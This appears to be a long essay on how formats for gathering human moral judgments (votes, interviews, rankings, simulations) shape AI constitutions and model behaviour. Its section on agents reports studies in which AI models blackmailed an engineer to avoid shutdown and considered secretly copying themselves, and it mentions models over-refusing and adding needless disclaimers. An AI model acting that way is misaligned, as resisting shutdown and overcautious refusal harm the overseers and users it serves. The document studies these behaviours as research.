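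The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* commits the company to keeping humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it keeps revising the document in response to real-world use, new capabilities and public feedback, and presents collective alignment as one way to honour its commitment to human control. The next revisions need not start from a survey, however. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the August 2026 changes, including clearer principles on how chatbots should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, but don't attribute any of them to a public consultation.

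A company has good reasons to keep the final say, since participants in a short online study don't see evidence of misuse and aren't responsible for the consequences. But a company that chooses the requests, generates the answers, interprets the rankings and approves the text can consult thousands of people and still produce a document that reflects little of their input. Publishing the raw responses, as OpenAI and the researchers behind the Polis vote did, at least lets outsiders draft their own version and compare it with the company's.

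### Honesty in three formats

The format could shape a rule for the earlier example, in which a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a dying friend a kind lie about an old quarrel. Suppose the same 100 people took part in all three exercises.

In the vote, voters would see a statement such as "The AI should not lie". If 95 percent of one group and 90 percent of the other agreed, it would score 0.86 and enter the constitution, perhaps as "Choose the response that is as truthful as possible". That instruction hardly helps here, because it concerns the chatbot's own honesty, and a chatbot can truthfully say that a lie would comfort the friend. The public constitution also includes instructions to choose the most helpful response and the one most likely to promote good mental health, and these might favour the lie. The model would have to settle the matter without the voters ever learning how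 it did so.

In the interviews, the chatbot would ask what matters in this conversation. One person's card might be about whether the user can find something true to say that would bring the friend peace, and another's about whether the friend can spend the last days without worry. If 60 people judged the first card wiser, a model following the moral graph would look for a comforting truth. The graph would not cover a user who has tried and found none, unless somebody asked about that case too.

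In the ranking task, the 100 people might see one answer that insists on honesty, one that recommends the lie, one that suggests a comforting truth, and one that asks about the friendship. Most might rank the comforting truth first, yet 60 might still rank the lie above strict honesty. If the Model Spec Ranker put strict honesty above the lie, the drafters would have to resolve the disagreement. They could write that the chatbot may recommend a lie to spare a dying person's feelings, or only that it should consider people's feelings when giving advice about honesty. The rankings are compatible with either rule, but only the first specifies whether the chatbot may recommend the lie.

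One person could give all of these answers without contradiction. Each format would record a different part of that person's view, and a constitution based on only one format would leave the rest to the drafters or the model.

### Separating format from everything else

The real exercises cannot show how much of this happened, because they differed in people and topics as well as format:

| | Polis vote | Moral graph | OpenAI's rankings |
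|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | 500 Americans | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| Topics | Chatbot behaviour in general | Three divisive requests | Many requests on contested subjects |
| Who wrote the options | Participants and researchers | A chatbot and the people it interviewed | Language models |
| Outcome | A constitution and a trained model | A graph of values, but no trained model | Proposed changes to an existing document |

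If the Polis constitution stresses impartiality more than the moral graph does, the reason could be the voting, the broader subject or the people who took part.

An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could randomly divide 1,200 people from one population into six groups of 200 and assign two groups to each format. All the groups would consider the same topics, such as white lies, political persuasion and medical advice. Two teams of drafters, working independently, would then each write a constitution of fixed length from each group's responses, for twelve in total.

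The comparison needs this repetition because two groups using the same format would produce somewhat different constitutions by chance, and two teams would interpret the same responses differently. Format matters to the text only if constitutions from different formats differ more than those from the same format. Training several models on each constitution would then show whether the differences carry through to behaviour. Huang and colleagues' two models were much alike on most of their tests.

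People who did not help draft the constitutions could judge the models. Some should rank the models' answers to specific requests, and others should read a description of how each model behaves and say which one they would want the public to use. Using only one of these tests could favour the constitution drafted from the most similar format. Reward models trained on comparisons, for example, did better in tests that used comparisons.

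## Whether values learned from text carry over to what a model does

The two models that Anthropic trained on different constitutions answered questions differently. Developers now also connect language models to tools, creating systems called agents that can send emails, edit files or spend a user's money. A value that shapes an agent's answers may not shape what it does with its tools. The model may also have learned something that happened to accompany the value in the training data, rather than the value itself.

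### A value tied to a writing style

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that learns from these choices could conclude that the patient values explanations or prefers family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of which kind of conclusion language models draw.

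Each model received 5, 20 or 40 choices that an imaginary user had made between two AI systems. In every choice, a moral value went with a trivial preference. For example, the user might always prefer a system that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test question then swapped the pairings, so the system that avoids harm wrote informally and the one that promotes justice wrote formally. The model had to predict which system the user would pick.

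Across nine models and 104,725 questions, predictions followed the deeper value rather than the trivial preference only 30 percent of the time. Every model scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the models were relying on the trivial preference. Showing them 40 examples instead of 5 made no difference. Having them reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 percent, and telling them to go by the deeper value raised it only to 33 percent.

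These predictions weren't necessarily mistakes. The examples didn't show why the user had made each choice, and some people do care about formality. Nobody gave the same task to people, who might also have followed the style. In a related check, Ashkinaze and colleagues told people which value the user preferred, and they predicted the user's choice correctly 91 percent of the time. The models also did well when told which values the options represented, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, read the examples in a prompt instead of training on them.

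The same ambiguity can arise in a reward model. In the example of the dying friend, suppose every honest reply is long, every kind lie is short, and 73 of 100 annotators prefer the honest reply. If the reward model gives one weight to honesty and another to length, the Bradley–Terry formula requires only that the two weights add up to 1. Weights of 1 for honesty and 0 for length therefore fit the annotators' choices just as well as weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Given a short honest reply and a long lie, the first reward model would score the honest reply 1 point higher, while the second would score the lie 0.4 points higher.

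The elicitation format can link a value to another feature of the replies. If a language model writes the options and always explains its honest replies at length, honesty and length will go together in every comparison. Collecting more votes on the same pairs won't separate them, but adding some short honest replies and long dishonest ones will. Ashkinaze and colleagues call the perfect link in their own study a worst case. Real data usually include some pairs that break the link, though a developer may need many votes if such pairs are rare.

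Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models could learn different values from identical examples of good behaviour if they had first been trained on different documents about a model's intended values.

### What models endorse and what they choose

Researchers often test whether a model's values carry over to particular cases by comparing the principles it endorses with its choices in described situations. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, worded each in ten ways, and paired each with several concrete cases. They measured how much the share of answers that followed a principle changed between the general question and the cases. If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in half the cases, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0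 Flash.

Some of these deviations are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians. When the swerve would hit two people, it kept the car on course, which counted as a deviation. But someone can accept one death to save five people without accepting two deaths. In another case, a model that had said it should avoid gender stereotypes had to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, a choice that even a model with no stereotypes would have had to make.

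Gu and colleagues call the choices in these cases revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the cases are still hypothetical. In their experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to carry out the one they picked. When the tasks were questions to answer, models strongly avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. A questionnaire could miss this, because a model can endorse honesty and answer honestly when asked, but still avoid such questions when it has a choice.

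*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) introduces a larger set of cases, AIRiskDilemmas, with 3,000 dilemmas for an AI system. Each dilemma has two possible actions, and a language model has listed which of 16 values support each one. For example, truthfulness might support reporting a lie in a clinical trial, while care and protection might support keeping quiet to save a patient. When a model picks an action, each value supporting it gets a win, and each value supporting the other action gets a loss. Researchers use the totals to rank the 16 values and can compare this ranking with the model's answers to abstract questions, such as whether privacy or truthfulness matters more.

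The values that models favoured in the dilemmas helped to predict risky behaviour on a separate safety test. But crediting every value behind an action raises the same problem as in the case of the family doctors. If care usually appears alongside protection, it can rise in the ranking even when only protection influenced the choices.

### When the model may stay neutral

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) used the same dilemmas to test how much the measured gap depends on the answer options. They gave 24 models the abstract questions and the dilemmas, sometimes forcing a choice and sometimes also allowing "equal" or "it depends". They left neutral answers out of the rankings, then calculated the correlation between each model's two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

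| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Llama 3.1 405B looks fairly consistent if it could decline to answer the abstract questions, and inconsistent if it could not. When allowed to decline, the models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 percent of these questions. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that a forced choice mixes firm priorities with arbitrary picks, and that removing the arbitrary picks leaves a ranking that better matches the models' choices in the dilemmas.

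The low correlations in the last row are harder to interpret. A model that answers "it depends" to 95 percent of the dilemmas leaves only 150 decisive choices for ranking 16 values. The resulting order could be mostly noise, even if the model is perfectly consistent when it does choose. "It depends" may also be the best answer to many of the abstract questions.

The protocol also affects whether more capable models seem more consistent. Among the 16 models with a general capability score, the more capable ones had a smaller gap when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. Under the other two protocols, capability and the size of the gap had no clear relationship.

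Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking into its system prompt, with instructions to follow it strictly. This rarely helped and often made the match worse. That may be partly because the instructions imposed a strict order on values that the models had often left unranked.

People also show a gap between the values they state and the choices they make. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. The average correlation was 0.32 for ten language models and 0.41 for 47 people. Such a gap is therefore not a sign that training has failed, and a model that learned from people might even have learned the gap from them.

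A questionnaire designed for language models did no better at predicting how they write. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about habits such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and had 151 people rate samples of their replies. The models' descriptions of themselves barely matched the ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09.

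### An agent that books a bullfight

Such predictions are even harder for agents than for chatbots. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe a model that learns its developer will replace it tomorrow. A questionnaire would state this plainly and ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to notice the news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would present self-copying as an option. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that training on comparisons of short texts has the same weakness as testing with them, though they call the evidence preliminary.

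*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a moral issue comes up without anyone mentioning it. Ten models acted as travel agents that could search for activities and buy tickets. In one of 13 scenarios, a user wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The seven options were a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five activities that harm no animals, such as a flamenco show.

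An agent choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7 percent of the time, and the worst two, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, avoided them 19 percent of the time. The researchers had deliberately made a harmful option the closest match to each request, so an agent that only tried to give users what they asked for would score below chance. They did not test human travel agents, who might also have booked the bullfight. They also did not report the same models' chat answers about bullfighting, so the experiment does not show whether the agents' behavior departed from the values expressed in those answers.

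When the system prompt described the company as one that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, the models avoided harmful options 17 to 77 percentage points more often, with an average increase of 48 points. Most of them could evidently take animal welfare into account but didn't do so unprompted. This prompt worked far better than the rankings of 16 values, perhaps because it named a few relevant concerns instead of giving a long list to apply in strict order.

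### From chat training to agents

Brazilek and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), research from Anthropic, as evidence that ordinary chat-based training doesn't carry over reliably to agents. That is only part of what the research found. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know why earlier Claude models had misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the data meant to make those models helpful, honest and harmless had come from chats without tools. They concluded that this had been enough for chatbots but not for agents.

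Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This lowered misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Selecting the examples with the reward model from RLHF worked even less well, and they believe this reward model was bad at evaluating how an agent should behave. When the examples showed the same good conduct but also included the AI's ethical reasoning, misconduct fell to about 3 percent.

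Kutasov and colleagues found evidence that chat data can teach an agent. They trained the model on chats in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The AI used no tools in these chats and faced no dilemma of its own. This small dataset reduced misconduct as much as one 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests, and the model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution before training, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

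Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises made the model improve faster in the tests, even though the tools were useless for the exercises.

The comparison between 15 and 3 percent is the most relevant one for developers who collect human judgments, because it suggests that a model may learn less from the right choice alone than from the choice with its reasons. But Claude wrote those reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that reasons collected from annotators would work as well. The tests also covered only a few kinds of misconduct.

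### Other causes of the gap

When a model's actions don't match its answers, the format of the human data is only one possible cause. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from fiction. The model would still have been trained on that fiction if annotators had judged the same chats in a different format.

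The travel agents may also have learned their priorities from ordinary text. They avoided an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare, although this pattern is based on only 13 scenarios. Wang and colleagues found preferences that training doesn't easily explain. For example, training often rewards models for tedious work, yet they chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative.

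To isolate the effect of format, researchers have to change how people express their preferences while keeping the model the same. Ellis and Huang (2026) did this in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, but they studied gambles instead of moral questions and prompted the model instead of training it. They had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received the instructions. Each then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new lotteries, some of which counted for real money.

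The copy given the choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the copy given the instructions 71 percent. The test also consisted of choices, which may have favoured the first copy. Much of the difference came from how people wrote their instructions, since instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices. Choices worked better for about half of the people and instructions for a quarter. When people had to pick one of the two copies to act for them, they were no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

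## Which format should count

Suppose a student named Ruth tells a researcher that it is wrong to harm one person to save five. A week later, in virtual reality, she pushes a man off a footbridge in front of a train to save five people. In one of the footbridge experiments, more than half of the students were like Ruth in that they pushed the virtual man but judged a similar killing unacceptable.

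Suppose a developer wants to use Ruth's responses to train a system that controls the fire doors in a factory. In a fire, the system might have to decide whether to close a door when doing so would protect five workers but trap one. Her stated principle counts against closing it, but her push counts in favour. More experiments couldn't settle which response the system ought to learn from. Some would go by what she endorses on reflection, and others by what people do when it matters. The developer could also ask her about the fire door itself, or combine several kinds of answer.

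### What people endorse on reflection

People sometimes act in ways they don't endorse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives the example of a guest who keeps eating chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. The paper treats a person's long-run preferences as their actual ones and impulses as obstacles to them. The argument is even stronger for moral choices. People who could pay to spare a stranger electric shocks kept far more money than others said they would, and few of them would want an AI to learn concern for strangers from their behavior.

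A person can reflect on a stated principle and drop it, so reflective judgment is different from stated principle. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) assesses what happened from the standpoint of the person's later self. Its measure of dissatisfaction is high if that later self would have preferred an alternative that was readily available, and the developer sets a limit on how much dissatisfaction to accept. If Ruth takes off the headset and says she panicked, her push shouldn't count, but if she says she had never really thought about the five until she saw them, her old principle shouldn't count. Some people who pushed in another footbridge experiment said afterwards that it was the wrong decision.

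*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a conversation with a language model to help people reflect on what they value. It cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their answers more stable.

But people can usually endorse something without giving anything up, and they may do it for show. Many people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but were less willing to buy one. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) warn that people who can write down any value often supply slogans, such as "Family Values", which may only signal their political side. Talking to a chatbot may not solve this. They note that after a long conversation, it is hard to separate what users wanted from what the model suggested and users accepted.

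Developers could require people to give something up to endorse a judgment. People who knew they were training an AI turned down money to make it fairer, although the sums were tiny. But requiring a sacrifice wouldn't settle which reflections to trust. Economists have tried to correct for the effects of ignorance or addiction on people's preferences, and Edelman and colleagues point out that this requires first deciding what counts as full information and which circumstances to disregard. Those decisions can't be derived from the preferences themselves.

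The later self may not be a better judge, either. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that preferences can drift, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, without becoming better informed. If a chatbot gradually talked Ruth into approving of sacrifice, a developer who checked only her final view would find nothing wrong.

### What people do when it matters

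The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about human preferences, because people cannot necessarily put their values into words. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would never have chosen but forgot to rule out. In their experiment with lotteries, an AI that had seen only two of a person's choices predicted the person's later choices as well as an AI that had read the person's instructions.

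Behaviour also has the advantage of a full context. Ruth's principle covers every case in which harming one person would save five, and she can't have pictured them all. When she had to act, she saw the people about to die. Someone who trusts behaviour could say that she discovered on the footbridge how much the five mattered to her.

However, an AI that learns from behaviour can also learn people's failings, because the same act can have many causes. Edelman and colleagues observe that someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether they do so from ambition or social pressure. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) adds that circumstances can prevent people from acting on their values at all.

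Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem. In principle, a person's behaviour fits both the theory that they are trying to get what they want and the absurd theory that they want the opposite and systematically defeat themselves. A learner can only rule out the second theory by assuming something about how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and thought, which would give more weight to decisions that follow longer deliberation. This is reasonable, but it again favours reflection, and it would give little weight to Ruth's push, since she had ten seconds to decide.

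Even a good human decision may be a poor model for an AI, because the AI is not in the same position. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* reports an argument by Nyholm and Smids that trolley cases leave out moral and legal liability, which people ought to take into account when they decide how a car should behave in an accident. The factory's engineers are in a similar position. They decide months before any fire and have time to consult the workers. If they copied Ruth's decision, they wouldn't have the excuse of fear and haste that she might have.

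It is also hard to learn about killing from enacted choices. Ruth's push was an immersive choice, and experiments with smaller, real harms have given conflicting results about which way real stakes shift people's choices. For the fire doors, the developer would therefore have to rely on substitutes.

### Judgments about the AI's own cases

Neither of Ruth's responses was about a fire door, so the developer could ask her about one. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes collecting judgments about the responses an AI could give to particular requests.

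They tried part of the process with legal advice. They collected 33 questions, including one from the owner of a mobile game company who sells users' data and wants a legal strategy. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of response were appropriate, from a refusal to a specific answer, and which details mattered, such as whether children play the game. GPT-4 then varied these details to produce new cases. In the next step, members of the public rate how appropriate each response is, and how likely it is to harm them or others who ask the same question. An AI could use the results as precedents. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes how a decision-maker can do this by looking up similar past cases and selecting the ones that apply, instead of starting from an abstract guideline.

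People can often agree about a case without agreeing on a principle that explains it. Cases also leave less for the model to interpret than principles do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that a model told to do what is "good for humanity" gets the meaning of that phrase from its training data, and that it is hard to tell what meaning it has learned until the model is in use. But the paper reports that nobody had yet trained a language model on such a collection of cases, so the advantages remain largely theoretical.

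The developer could show Ruth a plan of the factory and three possible responses: close the door at once, sound an alarm and close it after ten seconds, or leave it open and alert a human operator. She might choose the alarm, an option she didn't have on the footbridge or when she stated her principle. The developer could then vary the details. Ruth might close the door at once if the lone worker had another way out, but not if the number at risk rose from five to eight. That would mean escape routes matter more to her than numbers in this range.

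Even a large collection of such judgments could miss what happens when a system applies the same rule everywhere. Jaques (2019) writes in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." Jaques argues that if self-driving cars always spared a baby at the expense of an elderly person, children could dart around a supermarket car park in safety while the elderly would almost certainly be run over. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, everyone would be safer walking in the road.

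The car park is an exaggeration, because the rule would apply only when a car couldn't stop in time. But even a rarely used rule can shift risk from one group to another, and people who judge one crash at a time may not notice. In the factory, a system that always closed the door on the smaller group would make it more dangerous to work alone. Workers might then prop the doors open, which would endanger everyone. Similarly, someone who wants old and young patients to receive equal shares of donated kidneys can't express this by choosing between two patients.

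Jaques adds that thinking about the whole policy can reveal better options, such as guardrails and well-placed crossings that make the dilemma less likely to arise. For the factory, that might mean a second exit. Feng and colleagues can accept much of this, since they offer cases to complement general policies, not replace them. But a developer who collects both must decide what to do when they conflict.

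### Combining the formats

A developer could combine several elicitation formats, as scientists often combine imperfect instruments. Written questions may make people look more principled than they are, and simulations may make them look more impulsive. Disagreements between formats would show the developer where to investigate. This approach resembles what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which, as Feng and colleagues describe it, a person considers general principles, judgments about particular cases, and the interplay between them.

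Investigation could resolve some disagreements. If Ruth repeated the simulation without the voice that suggests pushing and did nothing, almost everyone would agree to discount her first push. If she pushed again and still called it wrong, the conflict would probably be in her values, not in the measurement. The developer could also ask her to explain the first push, but should treat her explanation with some caution, since annotators have given sensible reasons for choices they never made.

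To correct for the formats' errors, the developer has to know how large they are. In the first footbridge study, the Bradley–Terry score of pushing was 1.39 points below that of doing nothing in the written answers and 0.85 above it in VR. Suppose the right difference lies somewhere between the two. If both formats are off by the same amount, the right difference is −0.27, and doing nothing scores higher. Pushing scores higher only if the written format accounts for more than 62 percent of the discrepancy. The developer can't tell from the answers how to divide the error between the formats. The researchers who ran the delivery game could check answers against the true rewards, but there is no agreed moral answer for checking the footbridge judgments.

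Choosing how much to trust each format is therefore partly a moral decision. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) makes this argument about combining people's judgments in general. Developers who hope to avoid moral theory by letting the public decide still have to choose whose judgments count, how to elicit and measure them, and how to add them up. Baum and Slavkovik think this only moves the moral problem into those choices, where it is harder to see.

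This is a good objection to the idea that combining formats is neutral, but it applies equally to using only one, which gives that format all the weight. If the weights are left unstated, something else will determine them. Ellis and Huang found that when people's choices and written instructions led to conflicting predictions, Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. A developer who gave a model both kinds of information might therefore get a different balance just by changing the model.

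Stating the weights also shows when they matter. In the lever experiments, most people diverted the trolley both in text and in VR. Any weighted average of the two favours diverting it, so people who disagree about how to weight the formats can still accept the result. For the footbridge, the result depends on the weights, so they would have to agree on those first.

### Whether preferences are the right target

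All these proposals can be used to find out what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target. A preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, which do not always produce a clear order. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where they face a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may think neither option is better, without thinking the two are equally good.

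Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another if possible, and finally decides. Ruth may have always thought it terrible both to kill a man and to let five people die. Perhaps only her weighing of the two changed between the question and the footbridge. In that case neither response was an error, and their average wouldn't describe anything she believed.

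Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people concerned have negotiated and agreed on. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, who respects the user's values, doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice, and may refuse to harm others. Annotators already work with such standards to some extent, since judging whether a reply is harmless is different from saying how much they would like to receive it. People might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories but still think, all things considered, that it shouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the preferences developers collect are only information about what people really care about.

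Edelman and colleagues make a related proposal for "thick models of value". A thick model includes what justifies a value and how it relates to other values, so that an AI can distinguish the value from a craving or a slogan. One way to build such a model is to limit what counts as a value, for instance by accepting only criteria that are part of living well and excluding mere means to an end, such as acquiring wealth. One of their main examples is the moral graph, which collects people's values on cards along with their judgments about which values are wiser.

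They say that this restricts the form of values without dictating their content. That is only partly convincing, because treating wealth as merely a means already rules out some people's view of a good life. They also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Asking about standards instead of preferences may well be an improvement, but the developer still has to decide how to ask. Edelman and colleagues write that to find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to ask about particular conflicts, such as truth against kindness, and needs a concept of integrity to choose them. Answers to questions about an AI's role also depend on wording. Fewer people thought that engineers should program a robot to sacrifice a miner than thought that the robot should do it.

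### What the annotator is there to do

The dispute is easier to resolve once the developer says what Ruth's judgments are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers lack time to consider. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn about a factual matter or about what a community believes. In the authority role, they help decide how the system should behave, and the designers have a reason to comply even if they disagree.

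The role affects whom the developer should recruit, what to ask and how to treat disagreement:

| Role | Suitable annotators | A typical question | Disagreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Mostly noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Often a sign of error |
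| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | Part of the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Needs a fair way to settle it |

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Concrete cases suit this use of annotators because the designers can judge some cases themselves and compare the annotators' answers with their own. If Ruth had this job, neither her principle nor her push would matter, because she would only need to judge what the company would want.

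If the developer needs to predict how people behave in a fire, such as whether workers will run back for a trapped colleague, people's actions are better evidence than their principles. A realistic drill or simulation would be useful, and participants should behave as they normally would, without trying to influence what the system learns.

In the authority role, by contrast, people help to decide on a rule and need to know that they are doing so. Some of Coyne's sample questions for this role mention how the developer will use the answers. The knowledge that made people stricter in the ultimatum game would distort a prediction of their ordinary behaviour, but people need it to have a real say. Their considered view of the whole rule would also matter more than their reaction to a virtual footbridge dilemma.

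Coyne warns against mixing roles that conflict. A company can't remove annotators who disagree with it and then claim that the rest speak for the public. A company that advertises public input but keeps control may seem to have handed over responsibility it still holds. By this standard, a company that treats a public consultation as non-binding advice is collecting evidence from the public without giving them authority.

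Coyne recommends separate procedures for different qualities, because different questions call for different roles. Designers may extend their own taste to a chatbot's tone, but should seek evidence on whether a dose of medicine is correct. Community standards determine whether repeating offensive song lyrics is acceptable. Whether a chatbot should take a stand on a political controversy is a matter for authority. Coyne leaves open how to weigh the results against each other, and suggests asking which of the three roles should settle that question too.

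The fire door is harder to classify. Coyne rules out the evidence role where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, so the remaining options are extension and authority. Extension keeps responsibility clearly with the developer, while authority gives a say to people who will have to live with the decision. Someone who believes the trolley problem has a correct answer would object that Ruth's responses are evidence. They would then have to argue whether people see moral truth more clearly in calm reflection or face to face with the victims.

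If the developer chooses authority, Ruth may not be the right person to ask. For Coyne, annotators have authority because they are a representative group from the general population, and that group could include her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may often be better to prioritize the people a harm would affect most directly. In the factory, those are the workers on both sides of the door. The developer could ask them about the whole rule, including whether they would rather have a second exit.
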